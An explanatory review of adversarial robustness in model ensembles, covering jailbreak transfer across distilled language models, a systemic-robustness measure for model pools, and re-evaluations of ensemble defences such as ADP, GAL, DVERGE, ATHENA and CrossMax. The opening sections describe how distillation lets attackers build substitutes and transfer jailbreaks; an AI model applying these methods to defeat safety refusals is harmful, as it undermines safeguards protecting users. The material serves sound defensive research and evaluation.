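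Models with similar representations often share a developer and training data, which could explain both the similarity and the transfer of jailbreaks between them. Angell and colleagues therefore increased the similarity directly by distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). They used only the teacher's answers to harmless prompts, and added the student's own refusals of harmful ones. The student's representations became more like the teacher's, and jailbreaks that worked on the student became more effective against the teacher. This is better evidence that similarity causes transfer than the correlation is, although distillation may change more than the representations. Distillation also gives attackers a way to build a close substitute for a model without seeing its answers to harmful requests.

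### How many attacks break a whole pool?

Many models have been trained on the outputs of a few leading ones, a practice called distillation. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, investigate whether this gives the models common weaknesses. They propose counting how many distinct attacks it takes to defeat a given share of a pool of models.

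Let the pool have $M$ models, and let $C(x')$ be the set of models that an altered input $x'$ defeats. The systemic adversarial robustness of the pool, for a target share $1-\delta$, is

$$\text{SAR}_{1-\delta} = \frac{1}{M}\min_V\left\{|V| : \Big|\bigcup_{x'\in V} C(x')\Big| \ge (1-\delta)M\right\},$$

where $V$ is a set of allowed inputs and $|V|$ is the number of inputs in it. If one input defeats all of eight models, the value for the whole pool is 1/8. If each model needs its own input, the value is 1. It is also 1 by definition if no set of inputs reaches the target share.

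Finding the smallest set exactly is too hard in general, so the researchers use a greedy estimate:

1. Optimise one input against all the models that are still undefeated.
2. Record which models it defeats and remove them from the list. If it defeats none, attack one remaining model by itself, and drop that model from the search if this fails too.
3. Repeat until the target share is reached or no models remain.

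With a perfect attack at each step, the estimated number of inputs needed to break all eight models would be at most 1 + ln 8, or about 3.1, times the true minimum. Real attacks can miss inputs, and nobody can observe how often they do. The estimate is an upper bound on the minimum, so a pool may be easier to break than it appears.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on three pools of 20 classifiers for handwritten digits. Members of the first pool differed only in their random starting weights. Those in the second also had different training samples and settings, and those in the third had different architectures as well. The third pool needed substantially more attacks than the other two at the smallest budget, and still needed more at larger budgets. This supports building ensembles from varied designs. However, the third pool was also the most accurate, and its members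 may have been harder to fool individually, which would raise the number of attacks needed even if their weaknesses overlapped just as much.

They then used jailbreaks on language models before and after training the models on outputs from a shared teacher. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1 in the first round of training and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second. The table shows the mean number of distinct attacks per harmful request.

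| Models to compromise | Original pool | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six in the medium pool | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| All eight in the large pool | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Half of the large pool | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

The large pool came from five developers, so the use of near-identical models does not alone explain the drop from 5.41 to 4.07. Some of the drop may come from models becoming weaker individually. In a separate pool of ten small models, systemic robustness at 85% coverage fell by 15.0% and average individual robustness by 5.3%. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also count a model as compromised if it answers the plain harmful request without any attack. Training that only weakened refusals could therefore lower the count even if the models gained no new shared weakness.

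Several attacks can cover a pool between them, but defeating an ensemble in which any member can veto also requires a single input that defeats every member. If one input defeats the first four of eight models and another defeats the other four, the two attacks cover the pool but both fail against the ensemble. A developer can't work out from a mean of 4.07 how often a single input defeats all eight models. Every request might need about four attacks, or one input might defeat all eight models on as many as 56% of requests while the rest need eight attacks each.

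## Do ensembles trained to resist shared attacks hold up?

From 2019 onwards, several research groups tried to train ensembles whose members have different weaknesses under attack, rather than just making different mistakes on ordinary inputs. Even if an input optimised against one member of such an ensemble rarely fools another, an attacker who optimises against the whole ensemble may still often succeed. The evidence that attacks on the whole ensemble usually fail is much weaker than the evidence that attacks rarely transfer between members.

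Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ensembles of three to eight ResNet-20s, which are small convolutional networks. Unless stated otherwise, the ensembles average their members' probabilities. The perturbation budgets below limit the change to each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.03 allows a change of about 8 steps on the usual 255-step scale. Nearly all the scores date from 2019 and 2020 and reflect the attacks available then, so better attacks can only lower them.

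### Disagreeing about the wrong labels

Modern networks classify nearly all their training pictures correctly, so training them to make different errors lowers their accuracy. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which encourages ensemble members to agree on the correct label and disagree about the wrong ones.

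Suppose $K$ members each divide their probability among $L$ labels. For a training picture with correct label $y$, delete the probability of $y$ from each member's output and rescale the remaining $L-1$ numbers into a vector of length 1. If $\tilde M$ is the matrix with these vectors as columns, ADP's measure of diversity is

$$\mathrm{ED} = \det(\tilde M^{\top}\tilde M).$$

This is 1 if all the vectors are at right angles to each other and 0 if any two are identical. For example, suppose two members each give a picture of a cat a 90% probability of being a cat. If one puts its remaining 10% on "dog" and the other puts it on "car", ED is 1. If both put it on "dog", ED is 0. If one puts all 10% on "dog" and the other puts 5% on "dog" and 5% on "car", ED is 0.5.

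The training loss for one picture is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(F^k, y) - \alpha H(\bar F) - \beta \log \mathrm{ED}.$$

Here $F^k$ is member $k$'s output, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the member gives to the correct label. $\bar F$ is the average output, and $H$ is its entropy, which grows as the probabilities spread out. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two diversity terms. Each training step runs all the members on the same batch of pictures and updates each of them to lower this joint loss.

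The entropy term is essential. Pang and colleagues prove that without it, the best solution gives the correct label a probability of 1, which leaves no probability for the members to distribute differently among the wrong labels. With the term, their formulas imply that in their main experiments, which used three members, ten labels and $\alpha = 2$, each member would ideally give the correct label a probability of only about 59% and divide the rest equally among three wrong labels that no other member used. They hoped that an attack that pushed one member towards "dog" would then push another towards a different label. But the loss controls the outputs only on training pictures, not on the altered pictures that an attacker would find.

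Pang and colleagues tested ADP against attackers who had full knowledge of the ensemble and used ten-step projected gradient descent. With perturbations of up to 0.01, an ordinary three-member ensemble was 23.4% accurate and the ADP ensemble was 48.4% accurate. At 0.02, their accuracies were 6.6% and 30.4%. The entropy term alone gave 43.2% accuracy at 0.01, so most of the gain didn't require the explicit diversity term, although the entropy term also raised the measured diversity.

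### Attacks that stopped too early

Tramèr and colleagues found these results suspicious. Under one attack, ADP had done better than adversarial training, which trains a network on altered pictures and was the strongest known defence. An attack starting from the original picture had also worked better than a nearly identical one starting from a random point inside the budget, although random starts normally help.

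The step size is a likely explanation. Each attack took ten steps of a tenth of the budget, so a colour value could move by at most the budget in total. A value that started above or below the original therefore could not reach the opposite limit of its allowed range. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack on the released ADP ensemble one change at a time, keeping the budget at 0.01.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
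|---|---|
| Original evaluation, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per picture | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining pictures | 5% |
| The different attack repeated a few times | 0% |

The different attack starts from a heavily altered picture that the ensemble already misclassifies, then moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original. It helped because it didn't share the first attack's weaknesses. The original evaluation also used several attacks, but three were close variants of one another, and Tramèr and colleagues warn that if one of these fails, the others probably will too.

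Tramèr and colleagues found different faults in the evaluations of two other ensembles. In the first, by Verma and Swami, each class has a code of zeros and ones, and each member learns to predict one digit of it. The ensemble chooses the class whose code is closest to the members' outputs. Because each member learns a different task, attacks were not supposed to transfer between members. But the software passed the outputs through a sigmoid (which squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1), a logarithm, another rescaling and a second logarithm. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the resulting rounding errors had spoiled the gradients. As described earlier, this ensemble's implausible accuracy against very large changes was a sign of gradient masking.

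An attack that removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and used a margin-based loss cut accuracy from the reported 57% to below 20% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Accuracy fell below 5% when the attack also targeted each of the nine wrong labels separately, started from five different points, and kept any image that fooled the ensemble during the search, even if the final image did not.

The second ensemble, EMPIR, takes a majority vote of three networks, one with ordinary numerical precision and two that allow only 4 or 16 possible values for each weight. Its designers tested it with standard attacks, but none tailored to the vote, and reported 13.5% accuracy after 40 steps at a budget of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the members' average probability for 100 steps and cut accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of only 0.031.

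None of these re-evaluations needed a new attack technique. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of attacks with nothing to tune, which avoids the problem of a badly chosen step size. AutoAttack is a useful minimum standard, but it can miss much of a defence's vulnerability, as it did with the multi-resolution defence described earlier.

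Some attacks don't need the ensemble's gradients, so they can expose a defence that merely hides them. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested nine defences, including ADP and the error-correcting codes, against attackers without access to the defence's parameters. In their adaptive attack, the attacker uses the defence to label a set of training pictures, trains a substitute model on those labels and optimises pictures against the substitute. Seven of the nine defences improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network.

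### Gradients that point in different directions

ADP controls what members output, but an attacker follows gradients. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalised gradient alignment directly. If $g_i$ is the gradient of member $i$'s loss with respect to the input, their loss for an ensemble of $N$ members is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \lambda \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(g_a, g_b)\big),$$

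where $J_i$ is member $i$'s cross-entropy and $\lambda$, which they set to 0.5, is the weight on the penalty. The second term is the gradient alignment loss, or GAL. It is a smooth substitute for the largest cosine between any two members, which would be hard to minimise directly.

Each training step computes every member's input gradient and then adjusts the members' parameters to lower both the classification loss and the alignment between these gradients. Kariyappa and Qureshi also trained on copies of the pictures with random noise, so that the gradients would differ around each picture as well as at the picture itself. The usual artificial neuron outputs zero for every negative input, which puts many zeros in the gradients and makes the penalty less effective. They therefore had to replace it with one that keeps a small slope for negative inputs.

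Kariyappa and Qureshi designed GAL to resist transfer attacks by an attacker who knows the training data and network design but not the parameters, and so optimises inputs against a separately trained ensemble. At a perturbation budget of 0.03, the strongest of five attack methods left an ordinary ensemble of five ResNet-20 networks with 8.6% accuracy and the GAL ensemble with 50.0%. On unaltered pictures, the GAL ensemble was less accurate than the ordinary one, at 84.0% compared with 88.9%. Kariyappa and Qureshi did not attack the GAL ensemble through its own gradients, so their experiments only show how well it resists transfer attacks.

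Low alignment at the original picture gives little protection if the gradients turn quickly as the picture changes. Take two members with a margin of 1, and gradients that have length 1 and meet at right angles. Let $\beta$ be the most that either gradient can change per unit of distance. In the worst case, moving a distance $r$ directly against one member lowers its margin by $r + \beta r^2/2$. Moving halfway between the two members' directions lowers both margins by $r/\sqrt{2} + \beta r^2/2$. The attack succeeds when the reduction reaches 1, which gives these worst-case distances:

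| $\beta$ | To fool one member | To fool both | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear members) | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 1.07 |

When $\beta$ is large, the second member adds almost nothing to the guaranteed distance, even though its gradient starts at right angles to the first member's.

*TRS* (2021), short for "Transferability Reduced Ensemble", therefore encourages smoothness as well as different gradients. A smooth model is one whose gradient changes only gradually as the input moves. The training loss is

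$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(F_i(x),y) + \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRS}}(F_i,F_j,x),$$

where $F_i(x)$ is member $i$'s output for picture $x$ and $y$ is the correct label. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRS}}$ is the penalty on a pair of members for similar gradients and lack of smoothness, and the fraction in front turns the sum into an average over all pairs. Two adjustable weights inside the penalty, $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_b$, let the builder trade accuracy on ordinary pictures for robustness. Each training step lowers the average classification loss and the average penalty together. Like GAL, the method aims to reduce transfer.

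Alam, Datta and colleagues (2021), in *PARL*, penalise the cosine between two members' gradients, summed over all hidden layers, because the final gradient depends on all the layers before it. They report better resistance to transfer attacks than earlier ensemble methods.

### Training on pictures that fool the other members

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, looked for the patterns that fool each member and trained the others to ignore them. Take a picture $x_s$ of a dog and a picture $x$ of a cat. Layer $l$ of member $j$ turns any picture $z$ into a list of numbers, $f_j^l(z)$. The method searches close to the dog for a picture to which this layer responds as if it were the cat:

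$$x'_j = \arg\min_z \big\|f_j^l(z)-f_j^l(x)\big\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z-x_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

The last condition lets each colour value change by at most $\varepsilon$. A person still sees a dog in the result, but member $j$ will probably label it a cat. If another member also labels it a cat, the two share a weakness. Yang and colleagues therefore measure the diversity of a pair by each member's loss for the label "cat" on pictures made to fool the other. A high loss means that pictures that fool one member don't fool the other in the same way.

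Training can't simply maximise this quantity, because it has no upper limit. Instead, member $i$ learns to give the altered dogs their true label, $y_s$:

$$\min_{f_i}\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathcal{L}_{f_i}(x'_j,\,y_s).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{f_i}$ is member $i$'s cross-entropy, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random pairs of pictures and random layers. An earlier form of the objective also included the loss on unaltered pictures. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) calls the remaining loss "adversarial vulnerability diversity", but a member lowers it by being right about pictures that fool the others, not by disagreeing as such.

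DVERGE starts with networks that have already had ordinary training. For each batch, it makes one set of altered pictures against each member, then updates every member once on the sets made against the others. Adversarial training instead trains a network on attacks against itself, which forces it to stop relying on fragile patterns. A DVERGE member can keep using such patterns as long as they differ from those of the other members, which helps preserve accuracy on ordinary pictures.

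Yang and colleagues built DVERGE mainly to resist transfer attacks, but they also tested it against attackers with full knowledge and ran the same tests on ADP and GAL. The table gives their results for three-model ensembles at a budget of 0.03.

| | Attacks on one member that fool another | Accuracy under transfer from ordinary ensembles | Accuracy under transfer from ensembles trained the same way | Accuracy under attack with full knowledge |
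|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 60–70% | 0% | 1.4% | 0% |
| GAL | Over 80% between two of the members | 39.8% | 13.8% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 3–6% | 51.0% | 23.8% | 2.2% |

In the transfer test, Yang and colleagues made 30 altered versions of each picture and counted it as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 correctly. DVERGE clearly did best, but its accuracy more than halved when the attacker trained substitute ensembles with DVERGE too. This attack requires knowing the training method but not the target ensemble's parameters.

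GAL's penalty may partly explain why one pair of its members is vulnerable. A true maximum would put all the weight on the most closely aligned pair, but GAL uses a smooth substitute that spreads the weight across pairs. If the pairwise cosines among three members are 0.8, 0 and 0, the aligned pair gets only 53% of the weight.

### Low transfer and successful joint attacks

In DVERGE, an attack on one of the three members fooled each of the others only 3–6% of the time. Multiplying the two rates suggests that it would fool both in well under 1% of cases. But an attack on all three together reduced the ensemble's accuracy from 91.3% to 2.2%.

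These figures are consistent. A joint attack searches for a direction that hurts every member, so it can succeed with a much smaller change than a transferred attack, as in the linear example from the previous section.

Averaging also makes the attack easier, because one member that is confidently wrong can outweigh two that lean only slightly towards the right answer. The results therefore don't show how well the same members would do if any one of them could veto a classification.

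The 3–6% rate may be an underestimate, because Yang and colleagues measured it with ordinary projected gradient descent. Better attacks raised transfer rates sharply in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. That benchmark used networks with standard training and a larger budget, so the DVERGE rate might not rise nearly as much, but a low transfer rate always depends partly on the attack used.

Some of Yang and colleagues' variations reduced the transfer of attacks between members without making the ensemble stronger. Fewer attacks transferred when they made the altered pictures with a late layer of the network than with an early one. But against an attacker with full knowledge and a budget of 0.01, the late-layer ensemble kept 31.0% accuracy, while the early-layer ensemble kept 39.3%. The early-layer ensemble's members shared more weaknesses but were individually harder to fool.

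In an ensemble of five, increasing the limit on the changes DVERGE makes to its training pictures from 0.05 to 0.07 raised accuracy against attacks transferred from outside the ensemble from 57.2% to 66.5%, at a budget of 0.03. Accuracy against an attacker with full knowledge fell from 48.9% to 42.3%, at a budget of 0.01. One pair of members became highly vulnerable to shared attacks, with 79% of attacks on the second member also fooling the fourth. Choosing between the two ensembles only by their resistance to outside transfer would therefore favour the one that was weaker against a direct attack.

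Even so, DVERGE did offer some protection against joint attacks. The table shows accuracy against an attacker with full knowledge.

| | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.02 | Budget 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble, 8 members | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| DVERGE, 3 members | 37.4% | 10.2% | 2.2% |
| DVERGE, 8 members | 56.5% | 26.3% | 10.7% |

Increasing the number of attack steps from 50 to 1,000 lowered DVERGE's accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points, so this evaluation did not repeat the mistake made with ADP. A different kind of attack might still lower accuracy further. Taken at face value, the results suggest that training for diversity forces an attacker to use a somewhat larger perturbation, and that adding members increases the required size further. But little of the protection remains at a perturbation budget of 0.03, which researchers commonly use for these images.

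### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training makes each member harder to fool, whatever the other members do. At each step it searches for the change that most increases a network's loss, then trains the network on the changed picture:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Yang and colleagues compared three ways of training an ensemble of five networks: DVERGE, adversarial training, and a sum of the two losses.

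| | Unaltered pictures | Transfer, budget 0.03 | Full knowledge, 0.01 | Full knowledge, 0.03 | Full knowledge, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVERGE | 91.9% | 55.0% | 47.7% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial training | 78.6% | 73.8% | 69.6% | 48.5% | 26.2% |
| Both | 83.4% | 76.6% | 73.2% | 42.2% | 17.2% |

Against a joint attack with a budget of 0.03, adversarial training kept more than nine times as much accuracy as DVERGE, but it lost 13 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered pictures. Training three members took 11.5 hours with adversarial training and 10.5 with DVERGE, compared with one hour for an ordinary ensemble.

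Adding DVERGE to adversarial training raised accuracy on unaltered pictures and under weak or transferred attacks, but lowered it by 6.3 points under the joint attack at 0.03 and by 9.0 points at 0.05. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the networks' limited capacity, because using more of it for varied but fragile patterns leaves less for patterns that survive an attack.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of diversity, because the two methods trained on different attacks. Plain adversarial training used pictures altered against the whole ensemble, while the combined method used pictures altered against each member separately. Yang and colleagues chose whichever version worked best in each case. The combined method's losses at larger budgets may come partly from training on attacks not aimed at the ensemble as a whole.

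Adding members to an adversarially trained ensemble made little difference to its robustness. Ensembles of three, five and eight members had 48.2%, 48.5% and 48.9% accuracy under attack at a perturbation budget of 0.03. With DVERGE added, accuracy fell as the ensemble grew, from 44.1% with three members to 40.8% with eight. Each member's DVERGE loss has one term for every other member, so it outweighs the adversarial loss in larger ensembles. When Yang and colleagues halved the weight of the DVERGE loss for eight members, robustness at large budgets improved but accuracy on unaltered images fell.

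Two earlier studies reported gains from combining diversity training with adversarial training. Pang and colleagues found that ADP raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ensemble from 32.8% to 36.2% at a budget of 0.02, but they used the same ten-step attack that had made ADP alone look more robust than it was. Kariyappa and Qureshi found that combining GAL with training on pictures altered against a separate fixed network raised accuracy from 65.9% to 71.3% at a budget of 0.03, but only against transfer attacks.

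Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training are less robust than adversarial training alone. One cause is that the training attack misses altered pictures that a stronger attack would find, so the model never learns to resist them. An ensemble that hides its gradients can therefore weaken the attacks used to train it as well as those used to evaluate it.

*CARE* (2024), a study of ensembles in security applications, reports that an adaptive attack easily defeats a simple ensemble defence. It proposes a form of adversarial training that also searches for the most robust way to weight the ensemble's members, and reports that this resists both adaptive attacks and several attack methods at once. Pang and colleagues' first results for ADP also looked strong, so the claim needs testing by attackers who did not design the defence.

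## Do combinations of dissimilar defences hold up?

The members of a jointly trained ensemble usually share a network design, which may be one reason a single altered picture can fool them all. Other ensembles combine parts that work in different ways, such as image filters, detectors of altered inputs or separate layers of a network. There is less reason to expect an input that defeats one of these parts to defeat the others.

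In 2017 He and colleagues tested three combinations of this kind, and an attacker with full knowledge defeated all three. The attack searched for a picture $x'$ that minimised

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,J\big(F(x'),y\big).$$

The first term is the squared distance from the original picture $x$. $J$ is a penalty that falls as the classifier $F$ gets closer to the desired mistake about the label $y$, and $c$ is its weight. The researchers used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. They compared defences by the average distance the attacker needed, because the attacks almost always succeeded. A strong combination should require a much larger distance than its strongest part.

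### Filters and specialists

Feature squeezing compares a network's predictions with and without two filters, colour reduction and smoothing. The filters should complement each other, since colour reduction removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. The method's designers reported 99.74% accuracy at telling altered pictures from normal ones, but only against static attacks.

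Reducing the colours involves rounding, which leaves no useful gradient, so He and colleagues computed gradients from the original and smoothed pictures only. They still ran all three versions and kept only pictures that the system misclassified without raising the alarm. The table gives the average distance needed.

| | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
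| Colour reduction alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On the digits, beating the combination required a distance 23% larger than beating colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 the measured distance was smaller for the combination, at 0.601 against 0.945, but the 0.945 is evidently too high. The pictures that beat the combined detector kept all three predictions close together, so nearly all of them must also have fooled the classifier after colour reduction. The search against colour reduction alone evidently missed some closer pictures, so it is hard to say how much the combination adds on CIFAR-10. It clearly fails to stop an attacker, since a distance of 0.601, spread evenly over the picture, changes each colour value by less than three steps out of 255.

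He and colleagues also call the changes to the digits very small, which is more debatable. A distance of 4.76 spread evenly over 784 pixels changes each one by about 43 steps, which a person would probably notice.

The second defence, Abbasi and Gagné's "specialists+1", trains its members on different tasks. For each of the ten digits, one specialist network learns only the digits with which attacks most often confuse that digit, and another learns only the remaining digits. A generalist learns all ten, which makes 21 networks. If the generalist and every specialist trained on a given digit choose that digit, the system outputs it. Otherwise the system takes a majority vote, and low agreement suggests an attack.

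This rule helps the attacker. Exactly one specialist in each of the ten pairs can output a given digit, so the attacker has to fool only 11 networks to make a wrong digit unanimous. The other ten can't output that digit, so their answers don't count. He et al. added the penalties of the 11 relevant networks and succeeded on every picture, at an average distance of 2.50.

Fooling the specialist ensemble took a distance 81% greater than the 1.38 needed against an undefended network. However, the attacks behind the 1.38 appear to have accepted any wrong answer, whereas those on the specialists had to produce a particular one, which is normally harder. The ensemble may therefore account for only part of the increase. When the target was a digit commonly confused with the true one, the average distance was only 1.86, although the specialists were meant to catch these mistakes. Philippon and Gagné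 (2023) later acknowledged in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

### Three unrelated detectors

For the third test, He and colleagues combined three published detectors not designed to work together, and let any one of them reject a picture. The first is a network trained to tell normal pictures from altered ones. The second does the same using the inner layers of the protected classifier. The third estimates how unusual a picture's representation is in the classifier's last hidden layer.

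Each detector $j$ gives a score $D_j(x)$ that is positive when it objects, so the ensemble objects when $D(x) = \max_j D_j(x)$ is positive. He and colleagues turned the classifier and the detectors into a single classifier by adding an extra label, "adversarial", with the score

$$\big(D(x)+1\big)\cdot\max_i F(x)_i,$$

where $F(x)_i$ is the score of ordinary label $i$. If any detector objects, the first factor exceeds 1 and the extra label wins. An attacker who makes some wrong ordinary label win has therefore fooled the classifier and all three detectors, and can find such a picture with the same search as before.

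The average distance on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 with no detectors to 0.18 with all three. (The 0.11 differs from the 0.214 above because the network was different.) He and colleagues state that 0.18 is only slightly more than the strongest detector requires alone, though they give no separate figure for that detector.

They also optimised pictures against one detector at a time and tested them on the others.

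| Optimised against | Gets past the picture detector | Gets past the inner-layer detector | Gets past the last-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Last-layer detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The last-layer detector adds very little, since pictures that beat either of the others nearly always beat it too. Of the pictures optimised against the inner-layer detector alone, 49% failed against the picture detector and 8% against the last-layer one, so at least 43% must have beaten all three. The three detectors share many weaknesses even though their mechanisms look different.

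### Dozens of transformations

Three combinations of a few parts each don't show what would happen with many more parts. In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) accept that small sets of weak defences are easy to beat, but argue that a large and varied set can be strong. Each member of their ensemble first transforms the picture, for example by rotating, shifting, compressing or denoising it, and classifies the result with a network trained on pictures transformed in the same way. They built 72 members for handwritten digits and 22 for CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The ensemble combines its members' outputs by majority vote or averaging.

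Most of the evidence comes from attackers who didn't know about the ensemble. They optimised pictures against a single undefended network, and the ensembles usually made fewer errors on those pictures than an adversarially trained network did. Against these attacks on CIFAR-100, ensembles with mixed transformations had error rates at least 20% lower than ensembles that used only rotations or only shifts.

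Two further tests used attackers who could query an ensemble of 12 members. In the first, the attacker trained a substitute model on the ensemble's outputs and optimised pictures against it. Compared with an undefended network, the ensemble reduced the attack's success rate by about a quarter on average, but with a moderate perturbation budget the rate fell only from 72% to 60%. The ensemble did much better in the second test, where the attacker saw only the final label and searched along the decision boundary with up to 5,000 queries. The resulting pictures were 1.4 to 16 times as far from the originals as those that fooled the undefended network.

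Meng and colleagues also tested attackers with full knowledge. One of their attacks picks a member that still classifies the picture correctly, takes a single gradient step against it, checks which members are now wrong, and repeats until enough of them are wrong or the picture has changed too much. They measured the change as a fraction of the picture's L2 norm, the square root of its summed squared colour values. With a limit of 0.05, the attack fooled the majority vote of 22 members on 7.4% of pictures. With a limit of 0.275, it succeeded on 71.8%, and each picture fooled 18 of the 22 members on average.

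Meng and colleagues note that the stronger attack took 34 seconds per picture, about 170 times as long as an attack on the undefended network. That is a modest obstacle. If each of the 22 members had doubled the attacker's work, the total would have risen about four-million-fold. The work evidently grows far more slowly with the number of members than it would if they were independent, as expected from the earlier comparison of blind and directed search.

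They also argue that the altered pictures are easy to notice, and with this attack they probably are. Treating each picture as a vector, the average change was 0.22 times the picture's length, or about 28 steps out of 255 for a typical colour value of 0.5. But the attack takes fixed steps against one member at a time and doesn't look for the smallest change that works, so a better search might need a much smaller one. Their second attack averaged the gradients of all the members the attacker knew, over many random transformations. It succeeded more often when the attacker knew more members, and this took more computing time but not larger perturbations.

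On handwritten digits, an additional detector caught 89.8% of the pictures from the full-knowledge attack on ATHENA's members. That attack ignored the detector, so the result is for a static attack and is little evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker who knows about it. Meng and colleagues adapted the detector from code by Feinman, whose own detector was the last-layer one in the 2017 study. In that study, more than 90% of the pictures optimised against either of the other detectors got past Feinman's.

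Meng and colleagues explain ATHENA's results with a diversity measure of their own,

$$\psi = \min_i |S_i| - \Big|\bigcap_i S_i\Big|,$$

where $S_i$ is the set of examples that member $i$ classifies correctly. If the weakest of several members gets 80 examples right and all of them get the same 60 right, $\psi$ is 20. In ensembles of 2 to 14 randomly chosen members, $\psi$ tended to rise with size while the worst error rates fell, in one case from 50% to 26%. This is weak evidence that diversity caused the improvement. Each new member can only shrink the set that everyone gets right, so $\psi$ tends to rise with size whether or not the new member brings a useful difference.

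### Layers of a single network

A network's own layers can also serve as members of an ensemble. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, trained a small linear classifier on the output of each layer of a ResNet-152, a deep convolutional network. When they altered a picture of a dog so that the last layer labelled it a car, most earlier layers still labelled it a dog. They then attacked other layers and found that the layers fell into roughly three groups (early, middle and late), with each attack mainly affecting layers in the same group as its target.

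Their defence, the earlier example of gradient masking, combines these layer predictions and uses each picture at four resolutions. They designed its aggregation rule, CrossMax, to stop one badly fooled layer from dominating the result, as it could in a plain average. Suppose three members give the following scores, and an attacker has fooled only the third.

| | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 5 | 3 |
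| Member 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 30 |
| Average | 3.7 | 11.3 |

CrossMax first subtracts each member's highest score from all its scores. For "dog" and "car", this gives 0 and −2 for the first member, 0 and −3 for the second, and −28 and 0 for the third. It then subtracts each label's highest score across the members, which changes nothing here because both are 0. Finally, it takes the median for each label, which is 0 for "dog" and −2 for "car", so the ensemble outputs "dog". When the members are layers, which differ in accuracy, the rule uses the third-highest score instead of the median.

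Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, with a limit of 8/255 on the change to each colour value and no adversarial training. The best published models at the time scored 73.7% and 42.7%. Light adversarial training raised their results to about 78% and 51%. The top figures came from combining three of these layered ensembles, and the CIFAR-10 results used only 128 images. They attributed about 40 of the roughly 70 points on CIFAR-10 to the varied resolutions, 20 to combining three ensembles, and only about 10 to the layers.

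Each attack targeted one layer at a time, so the evidence about layers shows only how well attacks transfer. An attacker with full knowledge can optimise against many layers at once. The defence's designers relied on AutoAttack to do this, but Zhang and colleagues found it too weak. They retrained the network's last layer so that every picture was certain to have a slightly altered version that would fool the network. The attack code from the original evaluation found one for only 60% of pictures.

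Their own attack, described earlier, searched against a plain average instead of CrossMax. It reduced accuracy from 61.8% to 11.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 13.8% on CIFAR-100. A second team's separate attack, which starts with three times the permitted budget and then tightens the limit in stages, left accuracy at 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. The two teams' results are close, which makes a mistake in either attack less likely. These tests used 100 images from each data set and the models that the released code produces, which are somewhat weaker than the best ones in the original paper.

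An experiment by the defence's designers had already suggested that CrossMax was obstructing attacks without making the members robust. With an attack budget of 4/255, accuracy was 22% with CrossMax, 0% with its two subtractions in the opposite order, and 4% with neither subtraction. The success of attacks optimised against a plain average shows that CrossMax was masking gradients, although the designers had taken a similar comparison as a sign that it was not.

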